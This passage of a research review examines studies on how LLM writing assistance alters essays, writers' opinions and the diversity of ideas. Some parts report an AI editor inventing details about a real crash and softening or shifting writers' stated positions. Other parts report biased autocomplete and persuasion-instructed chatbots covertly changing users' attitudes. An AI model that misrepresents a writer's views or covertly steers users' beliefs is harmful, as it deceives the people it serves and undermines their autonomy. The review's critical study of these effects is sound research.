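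That edit goes beyond correcting grammar, but one example cannot show how often such reversals happen, and Abdulhai and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as qualitative. They interpret the examples as a shift toward supporting self-driving cars. The longer essays in their appendix fit that interpretation less well, because the models usually kept the writer's position and added qualifications.

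One student, for example, wrote that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help". GPT-5 mini's grammar edit changed this to "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help in the near term" and added that careful testing should continue. Another student, who supported the cars, predicted that traffic accidents could eventually cease. The grammar edit changed this to a substantial reduction and added concerns about hacking and lost jobs that the student had not raised. Both edits made the student's position more moderate. If this pattern held across the collection, the essays would converge on a cautious middle position without any of them changing sides. Testing this would require scoring the strength of all 86 positions before and after editing.

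A third essay shows why the students' own revisions are useful for comparison. The student began with a car crash that injured some of a roommate's friends, listed arguments on both sides, and ended up "wary" of self-driving cars and unwilling to buy one. After reading the expert's comments, the student took the firmer position that "we should not popularize self-driven cars". GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the refusal to buy one but made the essay more favorable to the technology, with the line "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology".

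Both versions are sensible ways to develop an undecided draft, and a reader who saw only the AI's version would have no reason to suspect a problem. But the student came to oppose the technology after having time to think, so an AI revision would have attributed a different opinion to them.

GPT-5 mini also changed the facts of the crash. The only cause mentioned in the draft was a slippery road. The general revision added "impaired driving judgment, and a momentary lapse of attention". The expanded version described "how ordinary that trip felt—laughing, distracted, in a rush", as if the writer had been in the car, but in the draft the writer was waiting for the friends to arrive. Asking for more detail invites some invention, but these details concern real people who were badly hurt, and one of them implies that the driver was at fault.

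### When people choose how much to use the AI

In these edits, the LLM produced the final text. To see what happens when people control the final text, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini to use however they liked.

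The researchers classed 28 of the 55 people as light users and the other 27 as heavy users. Light users reported that the AI had written less than 40% of their essay, and their chat logs supported this. Twelve of them did not use the AI to generate any of their essay. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 10% to 17% would count as about the same effect as a rise from 50% to 84%. The paper's introduction comes close to describing the figure as the share of people who changed their stance, which it is not. The paper gives the p-value as 0.017 in one place and as below 0.036 in another. Either would normally count as significant, but the discrepancy makes it harder to know exactly what the researchers tested.

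A more serious weakness of the comparison is that participants chose how much to use the AI. Random assignment makes the 55 people with access similar to the 45 without it, but the 27 who relied heavily on the AI may still differ from the control group. People with no strong view about money and happiness may be more willing to let an AI write the essay, and they would probably have written a neutral essay anyway.

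Self-selection alone could produce a large difference. Suppose that 40% of people would write a neutral essay with or without AI, which is 22 of the 55 people with access to it. If 16 of those 22 become heavy users because they don't much care about the question, then 16 of the 27 heavy users, or 59%, write neutral essays. That is 48% higher than the control group's 40%, even though the AI changed nobody's stance.

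The researchers decided who belonged in each group before analysing the results, so they couldn't choose a cutoff that gave a striking result. But participants chose whether to rely on the AI, and those who did may already have differed from those who didn't.

Comparing light users with the control group partly tests whether self-selection explains the result. If it explained the whole result, light users should write neutral essays less often than the control group, because most of the undecided people would have become heavy users. In the invented example, only 6 of the 28 light users (21%) write neutral essays. Abdulhai and colleagues report that light users resembled the control group in how they rated their essays and in where the essays fell on a map of embeddings. That fits a real effect of heavy use somewhat better than pure self-selection, but neither comparison measured stance.

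A better analysis would compare all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not, which keeps the benefit of random assignment. However, including light users would dilute the effect. If heavy use raised the share of neutral essays by 68.9% and light use did nothing, the group with access would have about 34% more neutral essays than the control group. A study of 100 people could easily miss a difference that size, so the experiment was probably too small for this more reliable analysis.

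### Where the neutral essays came from

The published chat logs make the cause harder to identify. One heavy user asked the AI for ideas, then requested an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that money alone cannot bring true happiness. Abdulhai and colleagues present the resulting essay as neutral. The participant asked for that thesis, but the AI's list of ideas had already included the point that money matters less once basic needs are met. The participant may have already held this view or may have taken it from the list.

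Another heavy user asked for an "objective" paragraph, a "subjective" one and then a way to bring them together, which practically guarantees a balanced essay. Although the two participants had never met, their essays take similar positions and cite the same 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which the AI described as showing that happiness levels off above an income of about $75,000 a year.

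Light and heavy use are also hard to separate. One light user pasted in a draft, asked how to make its ideas clearer, and opened the final essay with the AI's suggested sentences, word for word. The user had written that readers could "clearly see" that happiness doesn't require money, but in the final version money is "not strictly necessary". This small change is the same kind of softening that appeared in the essays on self-driving cars.

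The question may have encouraged neutrality. Many people believe that money helps up to a point, and GPT-4o had to classify essays expressing this view as for, against or neutral. It may have been more likely to label an essay neutral when the prose was formal and heavily qualified, even if the writer reached a conclusion. Human judges could test this by classifying the same essays. Repeating the study with a question that has fewer possible middle positions, such as whether a town should close a particular school, would show whether the effect extends beyond this topic.

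### Satisfied, but not in their own voice

After writing, participants rated their essays. Heavy users felt much less strongly than the control group that the essay was in their own voice (p < 0.001). They also rated themselves as less creative (p = 0.0385), but were not significantly less satisfied with the essay. Light users' ratings were similar to the control group's.

The result for voice is convincing despite the problem with the groups, because people who let an AI write much of an essay would probably not feel that it sounded just like them. The result for creativity is weaker, since its p-value is not far below 0.05 and the researchers compared several ratings. It could also arise because people who find writing a chore rely on AI more and think of themselves as less creative.

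Abdulhai and colleagues call the combination of satisfaction and lost voice a paradox. It may seem less puzzling given that participants earned $8 for an essay on a topic they hadn't chosen. Someone can be pleased to finish such a task without caring whether the result sounds like them. Also, finding no significant difference in satisfaction in a group this small doesn't show that satisfaction was equal.

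*How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, described a user study of 50 people. It also found that those who used the AI felt less creative and felt that their writing was less in their own voice. The two versions may share participants, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

### The evidence that meaning survives

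To check whether their rewrites had preserved the original meaning, Sourati and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each text and its rewrite, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95. In their sample text, a narrator strapped to a wooden chair struggles to get free. In the rewrites from a dozen prompts, from "conciseness" to "academic", the narrator is still strapped in, the straps squeak and the narrator can twist from side to side.

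Van Nuenen did a similar check on the personal stories. The average similarity between a story and its rewrite was 0.90 for GPT-5.4, 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Van Nuenen takes this as confirmation that the models mainly changed the stories' form and left their content alone.

Van Nuenen's scores are lower than Sourati and colleagues', but this doesn't show that the newer models preserved less, because the two studies used different encoders. Unrelated texts score far higher under some encoders than under others, as Liu and Shu's Reddit data showed. In Van Nuenen's study, random pairs of stories scored 0.22, and pairs from the same source, such as two Reddit posts, scored 0.28. Compared with those baselines, 0.84 is high, so each rewrite was clearly still about the events in its original.

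Abdulhai and colleagues' main map uses the same encoder as van Nuenen, though, a small model called MiniLM, so the encoder cannot explain why their findings conflict. The conflict has more to do with the studies' different standards for what counts as a large change.

Some geometry makes this clearer. MiniLM's embeddings normally have a length of 1. For two embeddings of that length, the straight-line distance *d* between them determines their cosine similarity:

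cosine similarity = 1 − *d*² / 2

On the MiniLM map, GPT-5 mini's "minimal" rewrites shifted the essays by 0.294. If that were the whole movement, the similarity between draft and rewrite would be 1 − 0.294² / 2, or about 0.96. The true similarity is probably lower, because the map shows movement in only two dimensions. Still, an arrow that looks long on the map can correspond to a high similarity score. Van Nuenen's similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.90 correspond to distances of about 0.57 to 0.45 across all dimensions. The stories may therefore have moved as far as the essays, even though only the stories were said to have kept their meaning.

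The same AI edits can count as small or large changes depending on what they are compared with. Van Nuenen compares AI rewrites with unrelated stories, and by that standard the rewrites barely change the text. Abdulhai and colleagues find large changes when they compare AI rewrites with students' revisions of essays that all discuss the same topic.

### Why a score can miss a reversed conclusion

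Neither standard shows whether the writer's conclusion stayed the same. Swapping the two nouns in "the perks do not outweigh the cons" gives "the cons do not outweigh the perks", which makes the opposite claim. The two sentences contain exactly the same words, so their Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero. An embedding can register word order, but it summarises the whole text. In a 500-word essay about self-driving cars, the swap would leave nearly everything that determines the embedding unchanged, including the topic, the examples and the tone.

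By default, MiniLM cuts off a text after roughly the first 200 words, so it would give the same embedding to two long essays that differ only in their final paragraph. Opinion pieces often state their conclusions at the end, so a high MiniLM score is weak evidence that a long essay's conclusion is intact. The cutoff doesn't undermine the shared direction that Abdulhai and colleagues found, since it also appeared with a second encoder.

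An edit can also score as a large change when every claim stays the same, because making the prose more formal can replace most of the words and move the embedding. The large divergences in the editing experiment therefore don't prove that the arguments changed. In the student's essay about the crash, GPT-5 mini's "minimal" edit reworded nearly every sentence but left the writer's position about where it was. The student's own revision changed the essay from undecided to opposed while keeping most of the draft's sentences.

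The kind of writing probably matters too. A story's meaning is spread over many details, so a rewrite that loses one still tells roughly the same story, whereas an argument's meaning can depend on a single "not" or "perhaps". Sourati and colleagues' sample about the chair has no thesis for an edit to reverse. Even in stories, a rewrite can lose some of the reasoning without lowering the similarity score much. Van Nuenen's rewrites used fewer words such as "because", but their average similarity stayed at 0.84 or above.

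### A test that would settle it

Researchers could test whether AI editing changes meaning by asking readers what the texts mean. Each writer would first record their conclusion, how strongly they hold it and their main reasons. Different readers would then see the draft, an LLM's edit or a professional copyeditor's edit, without knowing which, and write down what they thought the writer believed. If readers identified the writer's position as accurately from the LLM's edit as from the copyeditor's, the LLM would have preserved the meaning that matters to the writer. If readers of the LLM's edits regularly mistook strong opinions for weaker ones, LLM editing would be changing the writer's stance even when it reversed no conclusions.

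Researchers should simply ask the LLM to correct the grammar in one version of the test and to improve the essay in another, without giving it an expert's comments in either. They could also deliberately reverse the conclusions of some essays and calculate the similarity scores. If a reversed essay still scored above 0.95, passing that threshold could no longer be evidence that meaning was preserved.

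A larger version of the user study could collect the same record of people's opinions, much as Röttger and colleagues collected ratings of agreement in their study of political writing, and compare everyone who had access to the AI with everyone who did not. The researchers could then see how many of the heavy users who wrote neutral essays had been undecided before they used the AI.

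## Do writers come to share the views that the AI suggests?

An LLM can change what a text says without changing what its writer believes. Someone who lets an LLM soften an essay against self-driving cars may still oppose them as strongly as before. To find out whether AI help changes beliefs, researchers have to ask people what they think after they finish writing. They can then compare the answers with those of people who wrote alone, or with the same people's earlier answers.

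*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment to test whether writers come to share an AI's views on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to support social media for half of these writers and to criticise it for the other half.

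Judges rated the posts, and the writers answered a survey. The posts moved toward the assistant's side by about 0.5 standard deviations, but the writers' own answers moved by only about 0.2, so judging by the posts alone would overstate how far the writers' views had moved. In the survey, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

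Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only at the end what they had thought before the task, because stating a view beforehand might have made people stick to it. The assistant had affected those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people may have misremembered their earlier opinion or wanted to seem consistent.

### Biased autocomplete on five issues

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, and preregistered both by recording their plans in advance. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

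In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group wrote without AI help. Another had autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had programmed to favour the tests. As people typed, it suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could add to the essay by pressing tab. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before starting. Everyone then answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated topics to disguise the purpose of the study.

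People who wrote with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. This sizeable difference is roughly what would result if a quarter of the group moved from "not sure" to a firm "yes" and nobody else moved.

Reading the list had a weaker effect than writing with the autocomplete. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the influence comes partly from people working the biased views into their own writing. The comparison shows that new information alone can't explain the whole effect. But the list appeared once, before people began writing, while the autocomplete kept presenting arguments as they worked out what to say. A closer comparison would be to show people the same sentences at the same moments in a side panel, with no way to insert them.

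About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci's wording in the article, that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, is more ambiguous. It could mean only that the average still moved when the researchers counted them. These people also chose not to accept anything, so they may differ from the control group. That difference would probably make a shift harder to detect. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so those who accepted nothing may well have started further from the AI's position.

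The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task. Its 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the issue. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal began with "In my view", and the autocomplete added that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

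People who had the autocomplete shifted from their earlier answers toward the AI's position, while the control group did not. This is better evidence than the 2023 experiment because it tracks changes in the same people and covers several issues. An earlier preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that the essays also moved toward the AI's position.

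Suggestions can also affect decisions. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which people received AI writing suggestions while evaluating two job candidates, John and Jennifer. They offered Jennifer significantly less pay than John when the suggestions were neutral or emphasised warmth. The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions emphasised analytical ability and confidence.

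### Awareness and warnings

About three-quarters of the people given the biased autocomplete called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also denied that it had influenced them. People are somewhat more likely to notice a bias when they disagree with the AI. In the 2023 experiment, 30% of people who disagreed with the assistant noticed that it was one-sided, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

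In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. They expected a warning to reduce the shift in participants' views, but neither message did.

Warnings worked much better in a study of chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an LLM instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that LLMs can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. The notice cut the change in attitudes by 48% (95% CI 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the LLM would take made no significant further difference.

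The two results may differ because of how the arguments reach people. In a chat, the AI's argument arrives as someone else's message, and a reader who has been warned can discount it. Autocomplete continues the writer's own sentence, so anyone who accepts it has made the argument themselves. Results from Röttger and colleagues fit this explanation. They showed some writers a pop-up warning (for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme). These writers edited the AI's text no more often than others did, and preferred it to their own just as often. However, the study measured whether writers accepted the text, not whether they believed it.

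The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues may also have been too small to reliably detect a partial benefit from warning people about autocomplete. If they divided participants into four equal groups, each had about 274 people. If autocomplete shifted opinions by 0.4 standard deviations without a warning, and a warning halved that shift, comparing two groups of that size would detect the difference only about two times in three. Accounting for people's earlier opinions would improve those odds. Naaman's comment, however, suggests that the researchers saw no sign of a benefit.

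### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own idea

*Reactive Writers* (March 2026) gives the most detailed account of how writers go from seeing a suggestion to adopting its view. The researchers, including Jakesch and Naaman, had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then replayed each session to the writer, pausing to ask what the person had been thinking.

The process starts when a suggestion draws the writer's attention. It appears after a pause of a second or two, often while the writer is forming the next thought. One participant said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The writer then considers whether they agree with the suggestion instead of working out what they think about the topic.

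Accepting an AI's suggestions can take an essay in a direction the writer had not planned. One participant intended to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant suggested fake news, mental health and harassment, and the participant accepted these points because they "weren't wrong". Each point may have been reasonable, but together they changed the essay. The participant could reject any suggestion but had no control over which ones appeared. Some participants who rejected a suggestion still wrote about its topic, because they argued against it.

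Writers then personalise what they have accepted. One participant kept the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" but deleted "overall" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. This removed the only qualification from the AI's claim. The participant then supported the claim with personal experiences that explained why they had said it. Participants felt in control throughout because they could always change the text.

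In Dolan's article, Williams-Ceci mentions three possible reasons why opinions shift. People may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or have the AI's arguments fresher in memory. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Only the last would easily explain a shift in people who accepted none of the AI's text and did not write in its favour.

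The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so this analysis helps explain that experiment's results but doesn't independently confirm them. The odds of people writing about a topic were about four times as high when they had seen at least one suggestion on it. When the researchers counted only words that people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

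Those figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because autocomplete also responds to what the writer has typed, so someone who begins a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and shows a similar pattern. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while those with the favourable assistant wrote more about connecting with others around the world.

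### From persuasion to homogenization

None of this yet shows that opinions become more alike. As with style, if everyone shifts in the same direction by the same amount, people remain about as far apart as before. Opinions converge only if people who disagree with the AI move further toward it than people who already agree. Naaman points out in Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. That is a good reason to worry about small shifts, but they could change the result without making opinions more alike.

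Assistants with opposite biases could push people apart, as the two in the 2023 experiment did. AI writing help would make a population's opinions more alike only if many people used assistants with similar biases, the biases of ordinary products were strong enough to persuade, and the effect lasted or was repeatedly renewed.

There is good evidence that LLMs share a political lean, at least when researchers ask them for opinions directly. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 41 LLMs 46 policy questions from a survey of US voters, and every model's answers fell on the Democratic side. The lean was weaker when six sets of models answered 883 political questions from real users. All six leaned liberal on balance, but three LLM judges classed 64–81% of the answers as neutral. Autocomplete in an email program might lean even less,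 or differently.

It is more doubtful that LLMs' usual political lean persuades anyone. Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans hold three-minute chats about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Telling an LLM to argue for one side increased its effect on people's stances by 10.6 percentage points. LLMs without such instructions had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, effectively zero.

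That estimate compares the models that leaned most conservative on each issue with those that leaned most liberal, so it could miss an influence that all the models share. Aldahoul and colleagues also compared people who chatted with each type of model with a baseline group who had no chat or a deliberately balanced one, and again found no significant difference. The result is fairly strong evidence against a large effect from a single ordinary chat. It is weaker evidence about autocomplete, which may influence people differently, and neither Jakesch and colleagues nor Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested an ordinary assistant.

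Ordinary writing help may not push people's stances in a common direction. Readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues rated political paragraphs written with Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, than the same writers' unaided paragraphs. If writers came to believe the stronger versions, people on opposite sides would move further apart. The LLM-assisted essays about money and happiness shifted toward neutrality instead, so the effect on disagreement may depend on the topic and on how people use the AI.

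The best evidence on whether changes in opinion last also comes from chats. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after conversations about political issues. The effect of the AI chats had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. If the shift from autocomplete faded at the same rate, it would fall from half a point to about 0.07 on a five-point scale.

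The AI in those chats was trying to persuade people, and most of its effect still disappeared. But people may see autocomplete suggestions every day, so a single conversation is a poor model of their effect. New suggestions could renew a shift in opinion before it fades, and people could pass their new opinions on to others. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so their experiments can't show whether repeated use makes the shift grow, keeps it steady or teaches people to ignore the suggestions.

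## Do groups who write with AI produce fewer different ideas?

An AI can make people's ideas more alike by giving many of them similar suggestions, even if it doesn't take a side. To test for this, researchers give many people the same task, such as an essay question or a brainstorming problem, and let only some of them use AI. They then compare how similar the results are within each group.

### Essays and stories

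In one of the first of these experiments, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce 300 essays on ten questions, such as which things students learn at school are most important. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback. When writing with a model, they could press tab to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. They accepted one about 70% of the time, and each model contributed roughly a third of the text in the essays written with it.

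To compare ideas as well as wording, the researchers had an LLM reduce each essay to about seven key points. They measured how much essays on the same question overlapped using Rouge-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The average was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The 8% rise with InstructGPT was statistically significant, but the smaller rise with GPT-3 was not. The InstructGPT essays also contained fewer distinct points. Under one of four definitions of a duplicate point, 88% of their points were distinct, compared with 94% in essays written alone.

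The loss is small, and the significance test for the overlap scores treats the 300 essays as independent, although 38 people wrote them. But the number of distinct points fell under all four definitions. AI help alone doesn't explain the loss, because people used GPT-3 about as much as InstructGPT and their essays did not narrow. InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled one another more than GPT-3's did, so its users had less variety to choose from.

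Padmakumar and He conclude that the similarity came from the model's text and that people's own contributions stayed as varied as before. This is well supported for phrases, which they compared with the unaided essays, but less certain for ideas, because they could compare the writers' own key points only between the two AI groups. *Reactive Writers* found that people wrote more about suggested topics even in the words they typed themselves, so their own ideas may have converged somewhat too.

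Stories written with access to AI ideas were also less varied, though clearly better. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third had no AI, about a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Nobody could copy and paste the ideas.

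The researchers then had 600 readers rate the stories without telling them which writers had used AI. Stories by people who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher on novelty than unaided stories. They also scored 9.0% higher on usefulness, which meant how well a story suited its audience and how promising it was as a publishable book. Most of the gain went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand.

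The AI-assisted stories were also more similar to the others in their group, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one AI idea and 0.72 points with up to five. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases amount to 11% and 9% of that range. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because Liu and Shu's re-analysis suggests that some of the increase comes from the AI-assisted stories being longer.

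Letting people request up to five ideas from GPT-4 did surprisingly little for variety. They asked for only 2.55 on average, and GPT-4's ideas for the same topic may have been similar anyway.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer gets a better story by using AI, but if everyone uses it, readers have a narrower range of stories to choose from. The comparison assumes that each writer's advantage lasts as more writers use AI. Each reader rated only six stories, two per topic, and so had little chance to tire of a plot that GPT-4 had suggested to many writers. Someone who had read thirty of the sea stories might find the AI-assisted ones less novel. The advantage would then shrink, making the dilemma less severe.

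### Brainstorming

Essays and stories give one text per person, so they can't show whether AI narrows each person's range of ideas or only makes different people's ideas more alike. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) separated the two by asking people for lists of ideas. The 33 people in the analysis had eight minutes per question to list, for example, ways to make a stuffed toy more fun or what would happen if gravity became very weak. Each person used ChatGPT for two questions and, for the other two, Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down".

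People came up with 15% more ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards, and the ideas covered 27% more categories. But they were also closer to the average of everyone's ideas (d = 0.47, p = 0.038). Each person's own list was about as varied with either tool, so ChatGPT didn't seem to narrow individual thinking. It led different people to similar ideas, although the instructions had asked for ideas that nobody else would think of.

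The experiment had no group working without any tool. The cards may have made people's ideas more varied than they would have been with no tool, in which case the comparison would make ChatGPT look worse than it is. Ideas written with ChatGPT were also longer, which can raise similarity scores.

A re-analysis of some larger experiments avoids the first problem. In 2024, Lee and Chung published six experiments in which people did creative tasks with ChatGPT, with web search or with no help. They found that ideas developed with ChatGPT were rated as more creative, by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations according to *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"* by Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025), re-analyzed these data to see how much the ideas differed from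 one another.

The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that ideas were significantly less diverse with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments. The comparisons reuse the same ideas, so they aren't independent, but the loss of diversity appeared across several tasks. In the most extreme example, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people with ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle", and 94% of the ChatGPT group's ideas overlapped with someone else's, compared with none of the ideas from people working without it. The narrow task can't explain this difference, because both groups had the same brick and fan.

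Searching the web did not have this effect. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most distinct concepts. It also reports that GPT-4 gave more varied ideas than GPT-3.5, though still far less varied than people's. Both models are now old, and the improvement from one to the next can't show how close current models come to people.

### How more ideas each can mean fewer in total

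Each person in a group can have more ideas while the group as a whole has fewer different ones. Suppose ten people are thinking of ways to improve a stuffed toy. Alone, each has three ideas that nobody else has, so the group has 30 different ideas. Now suppose each asks an AI, which gives all of them the same four ideas, and each has time to add only one unique idea of their own. Each person now has five ideas, but the group has only 14 different ones, the four from the AI and the ten that people added.

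More generally, suppose *n* people each have *a* ideas of their own when working alone and *b* when they use the AI, which gives everyone the same *s* ideas. The group's total changes from *na* to *nb* + *s*. It falls whenever

*n*(*a* − *b*) > *s*

In the example, each person gives up two ideas and the AI supplies four in total. One person therefore gains two ideas, two people together have as many as they would without AI, and each further person adds two to the group's loss.

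The group lost ideas only because the AI's ideas replaced people's own. If everyone had kept their three ideas and added the AI's four, the group would have had 34 different ideas, more than without AI. But any two lists would have shared four of their seven ideas instead of none, so a measure of average similarity would have shown homogenization even though no ideas had been lost. Similarity scores alone therefore can't show whether a group has fewer different ideas.

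Anderson and colleagues also counted the ideas that only one person had. People averaged 0.74 of these with ChatGPT and 0.97 with the cards, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.108). The confidence interval runs from a loss of half a unique idea per person to a very slight gain, so the experiment was too small to show whether ChatGPT's ideas had replaced unique ideas that people would otherwise have had.

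People are more likely to replace their own idea with the AI's when they can submit only one, as with the toys and the stories, because using the AI's idea means leaving out their own. This may partly explain why the effect was so much larger for the brick-and-fan toys than for the lists of ideas.

### The number of viewpoints and the viewpoints themselves

In the study of student essays by Inoshita and colleagues, the prompt given to the AI determined whether arguments became more or less varied in depth, meaning the number of reasoning steps between a claim and its evidence. Simply asking the AI to improve the essay cut the variance by 47%, and asking it to rewrite the essay "in your own way" cut it by 52%. Asking for a stronger argument with counterarguments and rebuttals raised the variance by 89%. The pattern held for both essay topics, car-free cities and the US Electoral College.

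Other gains were less consistent across the two topics. The spread of scores for how many viewpoints an essay included grew for essays on the Electoral College but hardly changed for those on car-free cities. The spread of scores for moving between abstract claims and concrete examples grew on one topic and shrank on the other.

Essays also became more alike in how far their organisation departed from standard forms. The variance of these scores fell by 29–52% under all three prompts. After the plain request, the 34 most original essays dropped from 2.86 to 2.05 out of 5, while the 505 most conventional rose from 1.00 to 1.72. Some of that movement would probably happen without any editing, because essays picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time. This doesn't explain the fall in variance, which was measured across all the essays.

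These scores measure how much reasoning or how many viewpoints an essay contains, but not which ones. Suppose GPT-5-mini added the same objection about disabled commuters to several hundred essays on car-free cities. The essays could still vary widely in depth, because some students had given it more to build on. The researchers would then record more diversity even though the essays now shared an argument. Inoshita and colleagues interpret the greater spread in depth as evidence that prompts can reverse homogenization, but whether prompts can do this for ideas remains untested. Testing it would require comparing the content of the added arguments, much as Padmakumar and He compared key points.

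Another of their results suggests that revision moved the essays toward the model's own writing. The researchers had GPT-5-mini write essays on the same topics from scratch, and compared the average scores of each set. The revised essays were two to three times as far from the students' originals as from these AI-written essays. But they also differed from both sets in ways that a mixture of the two would not.

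### Where a person joins in

In most of these experiments, a person was in charge and the AI helped. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, reversed this arrangement, which is closer to handing an LLM most of a writing job. They divided the writing of a short story into six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. At each stage, a new person or a fresh run of GPT-4 Turbo took the previous stage's output and produced the next. In some chains people did everything, in others the AI did, and in the rest people took one role and the AI took the others.

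In total, 333 people and the AI produced 427 stories from four writing prompts. Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones, at 5.10 compared with 4.35 on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt:

| Who worked on the story | Diversity |
|---|---|
| AI only | 0.19 |
| AI, with human reviewers | 0.21 |
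| AI, with a human writing the draft | 0.28 |
| AI, with a human planning | 0.36 |
| AI, with human revisers | 0.40 |
| Humans only | 0.53 |

The figures for all-AI chains reflect how similar their plots were. Two separate AI chains both produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. From the same prompt, one human chain produced a story about an AI's joyful awakening and another produced one about scientists who feared it.

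Human reviewers made almost no difference, because they could only comment and the AI decided what to do with the comments. A human plan closed roughly half the gap between AI and human chains. This was more than a human draft based on an AI plan did, even though the writer controlled every sentence of the draft. The two were about equally varied at the draft stage, but the AI's revisions then removed more of the variety from the human-written drafts, probably because GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded and elaborated what it received, which kept unusual plots but not unusual phrasing. Meincke similarly suggests in Knowledge at Wharton that teams may do better to start with their own ideas and bring in AI afterwards.

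Revisers added the most variety, but they had the advantages of revising each story twice and having no AI change the text afterward. The revised stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four mixed arrangements, at 4.54.

Li and colleagues recommend human planning because they concluded that it increased diversity and kept creativity at the AI's level. The gain in diversity is clear, but the claim about creativity is weaker. After correction for multiple comparisons, stories with a human plan did not differ significantly in creativity from either the all-AI or the all-human stories. With about 24 chains in each arrangement, the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference.

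The AI's settings also reduced its variety. The researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo at a fairly low temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely words, and reused the same random seed. When they raised the temperature and changed the seed each time, the all-AI stories became more varied but were still less varied than the human ones at every stage. Giving each run a different persona had the same result.

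Stories can become more alike even without AI. In the all-human chains, diversity fell by 0.11 between the draft and the final version. For example, one off-prompt draft described a young man asleep on a bench, and the next person turned him into an AI waking up for the first time. The story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Some of the variety in first drafts comes from people not following the prompt, and losing that variety can improve the collection.

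### When AI adds variety

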